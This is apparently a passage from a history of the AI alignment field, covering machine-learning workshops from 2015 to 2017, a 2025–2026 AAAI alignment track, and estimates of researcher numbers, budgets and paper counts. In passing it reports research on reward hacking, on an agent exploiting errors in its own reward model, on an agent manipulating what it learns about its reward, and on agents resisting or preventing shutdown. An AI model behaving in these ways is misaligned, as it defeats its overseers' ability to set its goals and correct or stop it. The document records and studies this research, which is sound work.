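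At these workshops, alignment researchers could present their work to people who already cared about the social effects of AI, but most machine learning researchers went to other conferences.

### Reliability as common ground

The subject first came up at NIPS in a symposium, an evening event with a broader theme than a workshop. The symposium, "Algorithms Among Us", was part of the December 2015 conference, which almost 4,000 people attended. Its three panels covered the near-term effects of AI, the time until general AI, and research priorities for making AI beneficial. Krakovna, who helped organise the symposium, described it in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015).

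Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, compared worrying about general AI to worrying about overpopulation on Alpha Centauri. He argued that nobody can predict anything five years ahead, so longer forecasts are useless. Murray Shanahan, one of the symposium's main organisers, answered that someone with no idea what will happen after five years cannot rule out general AI in 20. Ng still thought that somebody should work on long-term safety, though it did not appeal to him personally. Shane Legg of DeepMind suggested that this work could include keeping a system's goals stable, making it possible to interrupt, containing it, and turning thought experiments like those in *Superintelligence* into formal problems.

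On 23 June 2016, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and five colleagues held a workshop called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in New York. A sceptic like Ng could have attended without discussing general AI. *Concrete Problems*, which Steinhardt had co-written, had come out two days earlier. The organisers included Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of MIRI, and Thomas Dietterich, who had served on AAAI's sceptical panel in 2009.

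Their call for papers, *CfP* (Steinhardt, 2016), began with a question that any engineer might ask: how can people be confident that a system which has worked well so far will keep working when its inputs are new, or when someone is trying to fool it? The examples were self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants. The workshop had three themes:

- **Robustness:** coping with strange or hostile inputs, and acting cautiously when failure would be costly.
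- **Adaptation:** noticing that the environment has changed, and knowing how to act in a new one.
- **Monitoring:** letting people judge for themselves whether a large system still works, and intervene if it doesn't.

All three overlap with *Concrete Problems*. Researchers could work on them without taking a view on superintelligence, but in the call the organizers also asked for systems that were "robust and beneficial in the long run", which recalls FLI's open letter.

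The workshop moved to NIPS for its second edition, in Barcelona on 9 December 2016. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley and David Duvenaud of Toronto joined the organisers, while Dietterich and the two MIRI researchers left. Open Philanthropy, CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence partly funded the workshop. The new call for papers, *CfP* (Steinhardt, 2016), made "value learning" a separate theme, including how to make sure that a system "reflects the values of the humans who use it".

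By December that theme had disappeared from the official description. NeurIPS's *NIPS 2016 Workshop Book* (2016) lists robustness, adaptation, monitoring and "awareness", meaning a system's ability to recognise when it can no longer make reliable predictions. The organisers may only have shortened the text, since Anca Dragan of Berkeley still gave a talk on "Learning Reliable Objectives". But most of the other talks were about ordinary engineering: a checklist for systems in commercial use, exploitable bugs in machine learning software, a debugger, and an aircraft collision avoidance system. The final discussion was about what makes machine learning hard to use reliably.

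The papers closest to alignment were not among the main talks. One, by Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike, studied an agent that learns its reward function while trying to maximise the reward, and so has an incentive to manipulate what it learns. Another, by Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Russell, looked at the disadvantages of making a robot too willing to obey. Krakovna (2016) picked out both in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*. She was happy with the amount of safety work at the conference but wanted more variety, because most of the long-term papers concerned inverse reinforcement learning.

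CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* counts 29 papers "in AI safety" at the workshop. That figure is fair if safety includes reliability in general, but far too high as a count of alignment papers. CSER, a sponsor, explained that such workshops "embed safety in the wider field" and give researchers somewhere to publish. The workshop's broad title helped with both, since a specialist in statistics or computer security could submit a paper without joining a new field. It also makes it hard to tell how many attendees were interested in alignment.

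A third edition of *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* followed at ICML in 2017. Its description again left out value learning and mentioned monitoring only in passing.

### Aligned Artificial Intelligence, December 2017

Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and Duvenaud then organised a workshop with alignment in its title, "Aligned Artificial Intelligence", with Dragan and David Krueger. It took place at NIPS on 9 December 2017. The call, NeurIPS's *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, argued that people who work for others often have incentives of their own, so designers should expect similar trouble with artificial agents. It gave reward hacking as an example that researchers had already seen.

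The organisers asked for work on three challenges in "value alignment": learning complicated rewards that reflect what people prefer, building systems that stay reliable when conditions change or their models are wrong, and allowing for the limits of both machines and users, who give incomplete instructions and make mistakes. Earlier workshops had also covered reliability, but here it was one part of a programme about human intentions. Like *Concrete Problems*, the call did not mention superintelligence.

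Six people gave half-hour talks. Satinder Singh, who had helped organise the large workshop on deep reinforcement learning the year before, spoke first, about when an agent should ask its user about side effects. Ian Goodfellow, Gillian Hadfield, Paul Christiano, Owain Evans and Jan Leike followed. There were also several shorter talks and a poster session with 12 presenters. The day ended with a half-hour discussion called "Open Problems in AI Alignment".

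Goodfellow was known for his research on adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that a neural network gets them wrong. The usual worry is that an attacker might use one to fool a self-driving car. In the slides for *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI* (Goodfellow, 2017), he applied the idea to what he called "The Alignment Problem". According to Krakovna, he argued that an advanced agent could fool its own reward function with no attacker involved.

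A network trained on human choices to predict how much people will like an agent's behaviour may be right about most behaviour but rate a few strange actions far too highly. An agent that acts at random will seldom come across these actions, but one that searches for the highest predicted reward may well find them, because their scores are among the highest available. The better it searches, the more likely it is to find them, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

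Goodfellow also argued that making the agent uncertain about what people want would not be enough. This directly challenged Russell's group, whose approach relied on such uncertainty. Adversarial examples can make a network arbitrarily confident in a wrong answer, so an agent that asks for help only when it is unsure would not ask. Comparing several networks and referring their disagreements to a person would not help much either if all of them made the same mistake.

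His argument gave machine learning security researchers a reason to care about alignment, and alignment researchers a reason to follow a large existing literature. It does not show how often an agent would find such errors in practice, which depends on how many there are, how hard the agent searches and whether people keep correcting the network.

Gillian Hadfield's talk "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" drew on economics. Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not specify what should happen in every situation. Its writers cannot think of everything, and some of what they care about is hard to define precisely. The parties may also exploit the gaps. Hadfield pointed out that a reward function has the same weaknesses, which lead to side effects and reward hacking. She proposed using the theory of incomplete contracts to study these failures systematically.

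Krakovna liked the comparison between contracts and AI objectives but thought the problem was harder for machines. People who sign a contract share much common sense, so a removal firm's contract doesn't need to forbid breaking vases, but a robot's reward function does. The comparison explains well why designers leave gaps in objectives. It is less useful for filling them, because people fill gaps in contracts partly with knowledge that the machines of 2017 lacked.

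The other three speakers were closer to the existing alignment agendas. The programme lists Christiano's "Learning from Human Feedback", Leike's "Learning Reward Functions" and Evans's "Machine Learning for Human Deliberative Judgment" without abstracts. Christiano and Leike had published their experiments with human preferences that year, and Leike's plan for reward modelling appeared eleven months later, with Krueger as a co-author. Evans's title suggests that he was trying, in work related to his FLI project, to predict the judgement someone would reach after thinking a question through, which may differ from their first answer. If so, he was working on a weakness of the preference experiments, in which people compared clips in a few seconds.

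Neither the programme nor Krakovna's report includes attendance figures, so the list of speakers is better evidence of the workshop's standing. Christiano, Leike and Evans could have met at an FLI event, but Singh and Goodfellow were established figures whom many NIPS attendees would have wanted to hear on any subject.

### How the rest of the conference treated the subject

Krakovna (2018), in *Deep Safety*, wrote that near-term AI safety was mainstream at NIPS and that long-term safety was "slowly going mainstream". Her near-term examples were Kate Crawford's keynote on fairness, the workshops on security, and a symposium on interpretability, the study of how to understand what a machine learning system is doing. Researchers at the symposium debated whether interpretability is necessary.

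Krakovna's best evidence on long-term safety came from outside the Aligned AI workshop. The main conference had accepted several papers on value alignment and selected some for talks, which only a minority of accepted papers receive. These papers included the experiments with human preferences and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' follow-up to the cooperative game. Krakovna found the follow-up encouraging but thought its cautious agent might avoid anything new, "whether it be lava or gold". Another paper extended the shutdown problem to groups of agents. A self-driving car behind another has a reason to prevent people from stopping the car in front, even if it is indifferent to being stopped itself.

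Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley, who co-wrote the paper on the cooperative game, ended his keynote to the whole conference by asking how people could make sure that very capable machines "care about what we care about", since such machines might one day be smarter than people.

Krakovna spoke at the interpretability symposium and tried to show its audience that they could help. She suggested that researchers who want an agent that doesn't mind being switched off could check whether it represents its off-switch internally and uses that representation to make decisions. She admitted that ideas like "broken" or "stuck" would be harder to visualise than the image features most researchers in the area studied.

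She was hardly a neutral observer, since she was among the people from FLI who had helped organise the 2015 symposium, FLI published her report, and she ended it by advertising FLI's new grants. But her summary was fairly restrained, and the papers and the keynote support it. By the end of 2017 a researcher could present work on alignment at NIPS without having to justify the topic, though this does not mean that most of those present thought the problem urgent.

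### Was there a workshop track by 2018?

By 2018, alignment researchers had held workshops but had not established a workshop track. "Aligned Artificial Intelligence" had met once, in 2017. "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" was the closest to a standing series, having met three times in about a year, but alignment was not in its title and, judging by the Barcelona programme, was not a large part of its main talks. Krakovna called the 2017 workshop a longer-term version of "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild". If the two count as one series, that series was 18 months old, while OPT was in its tenth year.

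The phrase is still inaccurate even if the safety workshops at IJCAI and NeurIPS later in 2018 are counted. An annual workshop that began in December 2017 could have met only once more by the end of 2018, and workshops are not a track of the main conference, however many there are.

In 2018, after three years of workshops on "AI, Ethics and Society" at AAAI, AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery launched a full conference under the same name. ACM SIGAI's *New Conference* announced published proceedings and a $1,000 prize for the best paper. Authors from fields where a conference paper rules out a later journal article could publish a one-page abstract instead. The first meeting took place alongside AAAI's main conference and included 57 papers. The programme for the 2025 meeting described it as a small gathering on what was then "something of a niche topic" (AIES, 2025). In 2025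 the conference sent 748 papers to reviewers and accepted 238. Alignment was one topic in this field, as it had been in the workshops, alongside fairness, law, employment and the rest of AI ethics.

### A track at AAAI, 2025 and 2026

AAAI appears to have held the first main-conference track named for alignment, at its conference in Philadelphia in February and March 2025. AAAI wrote in its *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* that the aim was to put these problems "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". The five chairs were Hadfield-Menell, who had given the opening remarks in Long Beach; a colleague of his from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; Yoshua Bengio; and two researchers from the AI company Anthropic.

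Reviewers were to ask whether each paper "situates itself within the field of AI Alignment" and discusses earlier approaches. That test would not have been possible at the 2015 ethics workshop, when the field had only just been named. The topics included scalable oversight, reward modelling and superintelligence. The keywords also included corrigibility, which MIRI had brought to AAAI ten years earlier.

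AAAI (2025) published the 66 accepted papers in a 586-page volume. The entire first ethics conference had 57. Some of the 66 directly continue the work of 2014 to 2018, such as a paper by Russell and colleagues on an agent that may resist shutdown when it knows things the human does not. Others have little connection to it, including papers on electromagnetic attacks on self-driving cars, image retrieval, and exam questions that teachers wrote with the help of AI. Fewer than a third of the titles contain any form of the word "align". The size of the track is therefore a poor measure of research on the alignment problem as Russell or Christiano understood it.

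The track ran again in Singapore in January 2026, and AAAI (2026) lists 106 papers in it, about 60% more. The conference as a whole was growing even faster. AAAI (2026) received nearly 29,000 papers for its main technical track, and reviewers considered roughly 23,000 of them, almost twice as many as the year before. The comparison is rough because it sets published papers against reviewed ones, but it gives no sign that alignment was taking up a larger share of the conference.

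## How many people worked on it, and on what budgets

Far fewer people worked on alignment in these years than the workshop programmes might suggest. In 2014, technical research on the problem took up the working time of about five people. By 2018 the number was probably between 40 and 70, while about 8,500 people attended NeurIPS that year. There are no official statistics, so these figures come from people who counted their colleagues or added up budgets, and from others who tried to reconstruct the numbers years later. Most counts are in full-time equivalents (FTE), so two people who each spend half their time on alignment count as one.

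### Five people in 2014

In a 2014 story about MIRI, Richard Waters of the Financial Times cited its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, as saying that only five people in the world were working on how to keep future AI friendly. MIRI, whose researchers were then replacing "Friendly AI" with "aligned AI" in their drafts, posted Muehlhauser's clarification on 31 October. He had meant that, "when you add up fractions of people", he knew of about five who were explicitly doing technical research on how to ensure that a smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact even while it radically improves itself.

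Muehlhauser wrote in a post for MIRI that the total research effort consisted of most of the working time of four people, Yudkowsky, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares at MIRI and Stuart Armstrong at Oxford, plus much smaller fractions of the time of people who did this research on the side, including MIRI's unpaid research associates.

He also listed the far larger number of people he had left out. Some did non-technical work on advanced AI, and some worked on the safety of existing or near-future systems. Others occasionally did technical work on advanced AI but had a very different idea of what "positive impact" or "radically improves itself" meant. Leaving out this last group is questionable because it makes agreement with MIRI part of the definition. Stuart Russell, who wrote about "the value alignment problem" a few weeks later, might not have counted. Five is therefore a low count,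 but its definition is unusually clear.

### The spending survey of 2017

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* was the first attempt to measure the whole field, which it did by estimating spending for 2014 to 2016 and forecasting it for 2017. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that encourages people to find the most effective ways of doing good, published it on 1 February 2017. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

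| Kind of work | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research at nonprofits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Technical research at companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical research at universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.26 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

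The survey's main forecast for 2017 was higher, at $10.5 million. It included a guess of $1 million for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that taught reasoning skills and had not yet published its plans. About $0.4 million of the difference remains unexplained.

In 2014 nearly all the money for AI safety went to MIRI and FHI. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had an AI safety programme, although many of these were small projects with FLI grants. Technical research at companies and universities rose from zero to 43% of total spending over the same two years.

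The survey covered projects that aimed to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines and that either described themselves as AI safety or were identified as such by people in the field. For organisations that also worked on other subjects, the author estimated what share of their projects was relevant. The survey left out people who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for reasons other than existential risk, and everyone who worked on near-term AI policy.

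The figures assign money to the year the work took place, so the 2015 total does not include FLI's 2015 awards. The author assumed that the winners spent 37% of their grants in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. If the figures include all $6.70 million of the awards, about $2.5 million of the 2016 total came from these grants. Only 13% to 28% of FLI's money had gone to alignment in a narrower sense, so spending on alignment must have grown more slowly in 2016 than spending on AI safety as a whole.

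The figures for companies are the least reliable. No company published what it spent on safety, so the author asked researchers roughly how much of their time they spent on it and assumed that each full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. At that rate, the $1.60 million for 2016 represents 5.3 full-time researchers and the $0.70 million for 2015 represents 2.3. The author also warned that the spending figures would exaggerate growth. Several researchers had moved from nonprofits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI, and someone who left a poorly funded nonprofit for OpenAI would count for about ten times as much spending in the survey without necessarily doing more research.

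Other records broadly support the totals for nonprofits. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) gives MIRI's revenue for 2014 as $1,237,557 and FHI's annual budget as about $1 million in 2013. Together these are about $2.2 million, more than the survey's $1.75 million, but the MIRI figure is revenue rather than spending, and FHI also worked on other existential risks. The forecast of $2.08 million for technical research at nonprofits in 2017 was also close. MIRI, which the author described as the only nonprofit doing such research, had a budget of $2.1 million that year.

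### Who was where at the end of 2016

According to the survey, MIRI was the largest research group, with seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million. DeepMind was probably second, with three or four full-time-equivalent staff, most of whom had just joined. That figure came from what people in the field had heard about hiring, and the company had not confirmed it. OpenAI and Google Brain had between 0.5 and 1.5 full-time-equivalent staff, though it is unclear whether that means each or both together.

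If the figure for OpenAI and Google Brain covers both, the four groups had between 10.5 and 12.5 full-time technical researchers. At least 7 of them worked at a nonprofit whose agenda, as the survey's author noted, had little to do with deep learning. *Concrete Problems* had come out six months earlier, but the survey found that the field still needed more senior researchers who could lead work. In August 2015, GiveWell had similarly written that very little of the attention to these risks came from people with substantial expertise in machine learning.

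These numbers also suggest that the survey's estimate for companies was somewhat high. The estimate implies that companies paid for 5.3 researchers over all of 2016, but they had only 3.5 to 5.5 at the end of the year, and most of DeepMind's had joined too late to cost much that year.

The survey did not count university researchers, but spending gives a rough idea of how many there were. If a full-time researcher at a university cost $100,000 a year, the $1.22 million for 2016 would have paid for about 12. Many would have been graduate students on FLI grants, and only a few would qualify under a strict definition of alignment.

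### Counts from 2018

A September 2018 count included 37 safety-focused researchers outside MIRI and 38 more who worked on safety part-time. MIRI had seven research fellows at the end of 2016 and added three research staff in 2018, so it may have had about ten. That would bring the full-time total to about 47.

Someone at CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley, estimated that it had the equivalent of 8 to 11 researchers working on alignment that year. The number was hard to count even for an insider, because new doctoral students arrived in August and some of the summer's interns stayed longer. The CHAI researcher doubted another person's suggestion that the field was small enough to count by hand, because many organisations did not make clear how many people they employed or which team each person was on. The researcher was also not confident of being able to name everyone on OpenAI's safety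 team.

CHAI's size shows how long it can take for funding to produce research. Its founding grant in 2016 was nearly as large as the field's spending that year. The survey's author had predicted that slow hiring at the new centres would limit spending, and two years later CHAI still had about as many researchers as MIRI.

MIRI's 2018 accounts are another reason not to measure staff by spending. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) put the year's spending at just over $3.75 million, 79% more than its 2017 budget and more than the survey's total for the whole field in 2015. About $300,000 went on securing, renovating and fitting out a new office in Berkeley. Another $170,000 or so went on nine interns, who stayed for two and a half months on average, equivalent to slightly less than two people working full-time for the year. MIRI also raised the salaries of some employees it had been paying well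 below market rates, and ran eight workshops to interest computer scientists in alignment. One participant from that year's workshops joined MIRI full-time and four became interns.

MIRI's income was also unpredictable. It raised just over $5.1 million in 2018, 12% less than in 2017. Cryptocurrency made up 42% of contributions in 2017, with a large influx that December at a market high, and 23% in 2018. The largest gift from an individual in 2018, $1.02 million, came from an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Open Philanthropy gave another $1.4 million that year.

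The number of people who wanted to enter the field was growing faster than the number of jobs. More than 170 people applied for the 30 places on a summer programme in AI safety that MIRI ran with CFAR in 2018. The year before, 50 had applied for 20 places.

The field was still tiny compared with the rest of AI research. There were 40 to 70 full-time alignment researchers, and 120 to 210 times as many people attended NeurIPS. Attendance is only a rough guide to the size of AI research, because some attendees were students or recruiters and many researchers did not attend.

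### Working backwards from later numbers

Several people have since estimated the field's early size from memory or from the organisations that exist today. In 2022 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wrote that the field had grown from about 30 researchers in 2017 to about 100, in roughly ten groups of ten. He later said that he had not looked anything up and had missed a year of growth, and he raised his 2022 estimate to 300 technical researchers. His 2017 figure is therefore a rough recollection, though it is close to estimates based on the survey and the 2018 counts.

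Stephen McAleese made two more systematic reconstructions. For the first, in 2022, he listed the organisations that worked on AI safety and estimated the number of researchers at each from staff pages, publications, LinkedIn and conversations with employees. His total was about 300 technical and 100 non-technical researchers. To estimate earlier years, he assumed that each organisation had grown linearly from zero researchers at its founding to its 2022 size.

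His second reconstruction, in 2025, used a longer list and a simpler assumption, that each organisation had always been the size it was in 2025. This gives much higher early numbers than assuming steady growth. For example, a group founded in 2015 that has 10 staff in 2025 is counted as having 10 staff in every year. If it had started with one person and grown steadily, it would have had 1 in 2015, 1.9 in 2016 and 3.7 in 2018.

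The numbers of technical researchers below come from applying the assumptions to all the organisations on McAleese's lists. Groups that have since closed are assumed to have reached their full size in their last year.

| Year | 2022 list, steady growth from zero | 2025 list, steady growth from one | 2025 list, constant size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 19 | 22 | 56 |
| 2015 | 22 | 25 | 56 |
| 2016 | 25 | 34 | 108 |
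| 2018 | 54 | 53 | 134 |

The assumption that each organization's size stayed constant is most clearly wrong for DeepMind. McAleese listed 30 technical safety researchers there in 2025, so the assumption implies that it also had 30 in 2010, when the company was founded. The 2017 survey found only three or four at the end of 2016.

Some of the founding dates are also too early. Assuming that group sizes stayed constant nearly doubles the field between 2015 and 2016, because five groups on the list date from 2016. One of them is Jacob Steinhardt's research group, listed with nine people. GiveWell described Steinhardt in August 2015 as a doctoral student at Stanford, so he is very unlikely to have led nine people a year later. McAleese had already called some of these dates rough guesses in 2022.

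A reader who was around in 2015 told McAleese that his figure of about 50 people for that year seemed too high. The reader said that at most 30 were then doing what the reader would have called research on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high and attributed the error to the constant assumption, citing DeepMind as an example.

Another reader noted that McAleese's estimate for 2016 had risen from fewer than 50 people in the first reconstruction to more than 100 in the second. The reader suggested that McAleese might have kept discovering people who had already worked on AI safety for years. If so, he was probably still missing many people, and the true number in 2025 could be 50% to 100% higher than his estimate.

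McAleese replied that the longer list and the new assumption could both have raised the early numbers. The table suggests that the assumption mattered much more. With steady growth, the longer list gives 34 researchers for 2016 instead of 25, and almost the same number as the shorter list for 2018. The upward revision is therefore poor evidence that the 2025 figure is too low, although it may be too low for other reasons.

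Assuming steady growth gives much more plausible totals for 2016 and 2018, but partly by luck. Applied to the 2025 list, this assumption gives DeepMind about 13 researchers in 2016, roughly three or four times too many, and CHAI only 3 in 2018, when it had 8 to 11. For 2014 it gives 22 technical researchers, more than four times Muehlhauser's count. Organisations do not grow at a constant rate, and a company can exist for years before it hires anyone to work on safety.

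### Who counts as an alignment researcher

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whom to include. The spending survey included people based on how they described their own work or how others in the field saw it. Under this rule, if two people do the same research on how a system can recognise its own unreliable predictions, only the one who does it because of superintelligence counts.

*New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working* (2022) has the most explicit rules about whom to count. It includes only people who work "directly" on reducing existential risk from AI. It leaves out people still training for such work, engineers whose systems might help safety research but have another main purpose, and people researching other harms from AI, even if their research helps indirectly. Its estimate was about 400 full-time equivalents, three quarters of them in technical research.

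The author spent about two days on the estimate, which combined three sources. For technical research, the AI Watch database gave 196 full-time equivalents, McAleese's figures gave 267, and an adaptation of an earlier estimate by Gavin Leech gave 580. Leech's figures included a share of relevant academic work, which may explain why that estimate is much higher. The geometric mean of the three is about 312. Adding a similar calculation for governance and strategy brings the total to about 419, which the author gave as roughly 400, with a 90% chance that the true number lay between 200 and 1,000.

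One commenter objected to the word "directly", arguing that the distinction left out many researchers whose work was technically indistinguishable from that of the people it included. The commenter also argued that it encouraged an attitude of "us versus them" when more AI researchers were becoming concerned about existential risk on their own, and that nobody could be sure which research would reduce the risk most.

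The objection is strong given what that estimate was for. 80,000 Hours wanted to know how neglected the problem was, since an extra person makes more difference where few others are working. Leaving out useful work because of the researchers' motives makes the problem look more neglected than it is. Motives and affiliations are more relevant to a history of how a field formed, because a field consists partly of people who think of themselves as belonging to it, read each other's papers and train students to continue the work.

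McAleese counted by organisation, which causes different errors. As he acknowledged, his totals leave out a researcher at an ordinary AI laboratory who spends half the week on new alignment methods. They also leave out academics who work entirely on safety but do not use that label. But they may include people at listed organisations who do much of their work on something else. One member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on subjects relevant to advanced AI.

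Researchers like Ian Goodfellow make it hard to count how many people worked on alignment in the early years. Goodfellow spoke at the 2017 alignment workshop, but he had not begun his research on adversarial examples for the sake of alignment. A count for that year could reasonably include all of his time, some of it or none.

The 2018 figure depends considerably on how part-time researchers are counted, because the September count found about as many of them as full-time researchers. The 38 part-timers add 9.5 full-time equivalents if they spent a quarter of their time on safety, and 19 if they spent half.

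### The estimates side by side

The estimates differ in both definition and method:

| Year | Estimate | Source | Who counts | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | About 5 FTE | Muehlhauser, for MIRI | Technical researchers on self-improving, smarter-than-human AI | Adding up people he knew of |
| 2015 | At most 30 | A reader of McAleese's | Researchers on existential risk from AI | Recollection |
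| 2015 | About 50 FTE | McAleese, 2025 | Technical AI safety researchers | Constant size; he later called it too high |
| 2016 | 10.5 to 12.5 FTE | *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* | Technical researchers at MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain | Conversations and hiring news |
| 2016 | Over 100 FTE | McAleese, 2025 | Technical AI safety researchers | Constant size |
| 2017 | About 30 | Todd | AI safety researchers | Recollection |
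| 2018 | 37, plus MIRI's and 38 part-time | September count | Safety-focused researchers | Count made at the time |
| 2018 | 8 to 11 FTE | A CHAI researcher | Alignment researchers at CHAI in Berkeley | Mental count |
| 2022 | About 400 FTE | *New 80,000 Hours estimate* | People working directly on existential risk from AI | Average of three estimates |
| 2025 | About 1,100 FTE | McAleese | Technical and non-technical staff at AI safety organisations | List of organisations |

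The counts made at the time deserve the most weight, since the people who made them knew many of the researchers personally. For technical work on alignment, they support these ranges:

- **2014: 5 to 10 FTE.** The lower figure is Muehlhauser's. Doubling it allows for people he left out because they saw the problem differently.
- **2016: 15 to 35 FTE.** The four main groups had at least 10.5 researchers between them. The rest depends mostly on how many of the dozen or so at universities qualify, and on a few people at FHI.
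- **2018: 40 to 70 FTE.** The September count comes to about 47 with MIRI's staff, and to about 66 if the part-timers spent half their time on safety. The lower end allows for safety researchers whose work had little to do with alignment.

The range for 2018 is the least certain, because it depends on how the September count defined a safety-focused researcher. A Vox article estimated that only about 50 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2020, which suggests the lower half of the range is more likely.

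All three ranges leave out strategy and policy. The survey attributed 46% of 2014 spending to strategy, nearly all of it at FHI, so a count of everyone concerned with advanced AI would be considerably higher.

### The field since 2018

McAleese's 2025 total consists of about 600 FTE in technical research and 500 in governance, policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. His list gives 40 technical researchers for Anthropic, which did not exist in 2018, and 50 for the UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023.

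He fitted a curve to his technical figures and found growth of 21% a year. That rate is almost certainly too low for the period since 2018, because his constant assumption puts too many people in the early years. If the field grew from 40–70 technical researchers in 2018 to 600 in 2025, it grew by 36% to 47% a year.

Readers corrected several of his figures for individual organisations. A member of CHAI estimated that it had 18 technical researchers, not the 10 on the list, and another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. The CHAI researcher also pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that described their work as AI safety. Most of these corrections would raise the technical total.

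In February 2026, 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* put the number of people focused on the most important risks from advanced AI at "a few thousand". The organisation thought McAleese's figure of 1,100 might be an undercount because it covered only organisations that explicitly call their work AI safety. Its own figure is also broader, covering misuse of AI and extreme concentrations of power as well as loss of control. The total was still small compared with other causes. The Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

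Based on his knowledge of the organisations, Todd was "pretty confident" that the number for misalignment alone was in the thousands rather than the tens of thousands. Neither he nor 80,000 Hours published a list of the organisations behind these figures, so nobody can check them the way readers checked McAleese's. Todd wrote that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a forecaster with a strong record but had not published them.

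## How many papers were published

Counts of AI safety papers vary even more than counts of researchers. For 2019, one count gives 9 papers, another gives 92, and figures from a third work out to about 4,000. Most of the difference comes from the rules for deciding which papers to include.

### A database built by hand

*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020) describes a list of research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Riedel and Deibel built the list to help donors compare organisations. They included a paper only if it contributed to making transformative AI turn out well and the research was done for that reason. The paper did not have to mention transformative AI, because some researchers leave it out for the sake of appearances. But they excluded any paper that somebody would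 probably have written even if nobody worried about transformative AI.

They set a low bar for quality and did not require peer review, but a work had to address other researchers. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* qualified because of its research content, while popular articles did not.

Riedel and Deibel asked 17 organisations that worked on the subject, including MIRI, FHI, CHAI, DeepMind and OpenAI, what they had published, and almost all replied. They also searched the references of review articles. They tried to include nearly all the formal works, such as papers, preprints, reports and books, that these organisations had produced since 2016, and found about 360. Their database has some 570 other items, including blog posts, older papers and work from elsewhere, but its coverage of these is patchy.

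The 360 works include forecasting, policy and strategy as well as technical research. The 17 organisations produced 73 technical papers in 2019 and 50 in 2020. The remaining 237 or so works are technical papers from 2016 to 2018 and non-technical works from all five years, so the organisations published on average fewer than 79 technical papers a year from 2016 to 2018, and probably far fewer.

Riedel and Deibel could not explain the fall in 2020. The pandemic may have reduced output, or the organisations may not yet have heard about their researchers' latest papers, but neither explains why non-technical work did not fall too. Technical papers from all sources totalled 92 in 2019 and 82 in 2020. With blog posts included, the total rose from 125 to 161.

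Riedel and Deibel dated a preprint by its first appearance, but changed the date if a journal or conference later published it. This lowers the counts for the early years by moving papers that people were already reading into later years. "Cheating Death in Damascus", a paper on decision theory by Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares, was available by 2017 but counts towards 2020.

### The argument over which papers belong

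Jacob Steinhardt, who had co-written *Concrete Problems*, questioned the list the day it came out. It included AugMix, a method by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues for making image classifiers more robust, but left out another robustness paper from the same year with the same first author. That paper had four times as many citations and would easily have topped the database's ranking for 2019. Steinhardt thought the main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind.

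Riedel replied that Hendrycks's papers were borderline and he would probably now exclude them, because he thought they would have appeared even if no research had been about transformative AI. He added the missing paper anyway, along with similar work by other researchers, but expected to drop them all at the next review. Steinhardt answered that about half of DeepMind's papers should then go too, since they covered almost identical topics. Riedel agreed that he would drop most of those.

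Steinhardt also objected to the rule itself, arguing that judging why somebody wrote a paper encourages people to rely on an organisation's reputation, which puts doctoral students at ordinary universities at a disadvantage. Riedel accepted that this could happen. But a list of everything relevant to AI safety would have been far too long for him and Deibel to maintain, and a list limited to papers that mention transformative AI would have missed researchers at institutions where the subject seemed too strange.

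Their rule was a reasonable compromise, but two well-informed people could disagree about whether to count half of a leading laboratory's papers. The figure of 360 is therefore much less exact than readers might expect from a hand-built list.

### Organisations that published little

A writer using the name Larks reviewed the field's research for donors every year from 2016 to 2021, organisation by organisation. Riedel and Deibel used these reviews to find papers and then gave Larks lists for the 2020 edition, so the reviews are not an independent check on their work.

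As that edition discusses, MIRI had stopped publishing its research by default, which is an important limit on any comparison of organisations by output. MIRI had been the largest research group at the end of 2016. Apart from some blog posts, its only works from 2020 in the database were papers that had first appeared as preprints several years earlier. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (*AI safety*, 2020) attributed MIRI's decision to security reasons. By then the largest contributors of technical papers were CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI.

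Other organisations did work that mostly doesn't appear in a list of papers. AI Impacts, which had received one of FLI's small grants in 2015, put much of its research on a blog and a wiki. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative supported researchers without requiring them to acknowledge it. A donor who compared organisations by their number of papers would have undervalued both.

### Preprints and forum posts

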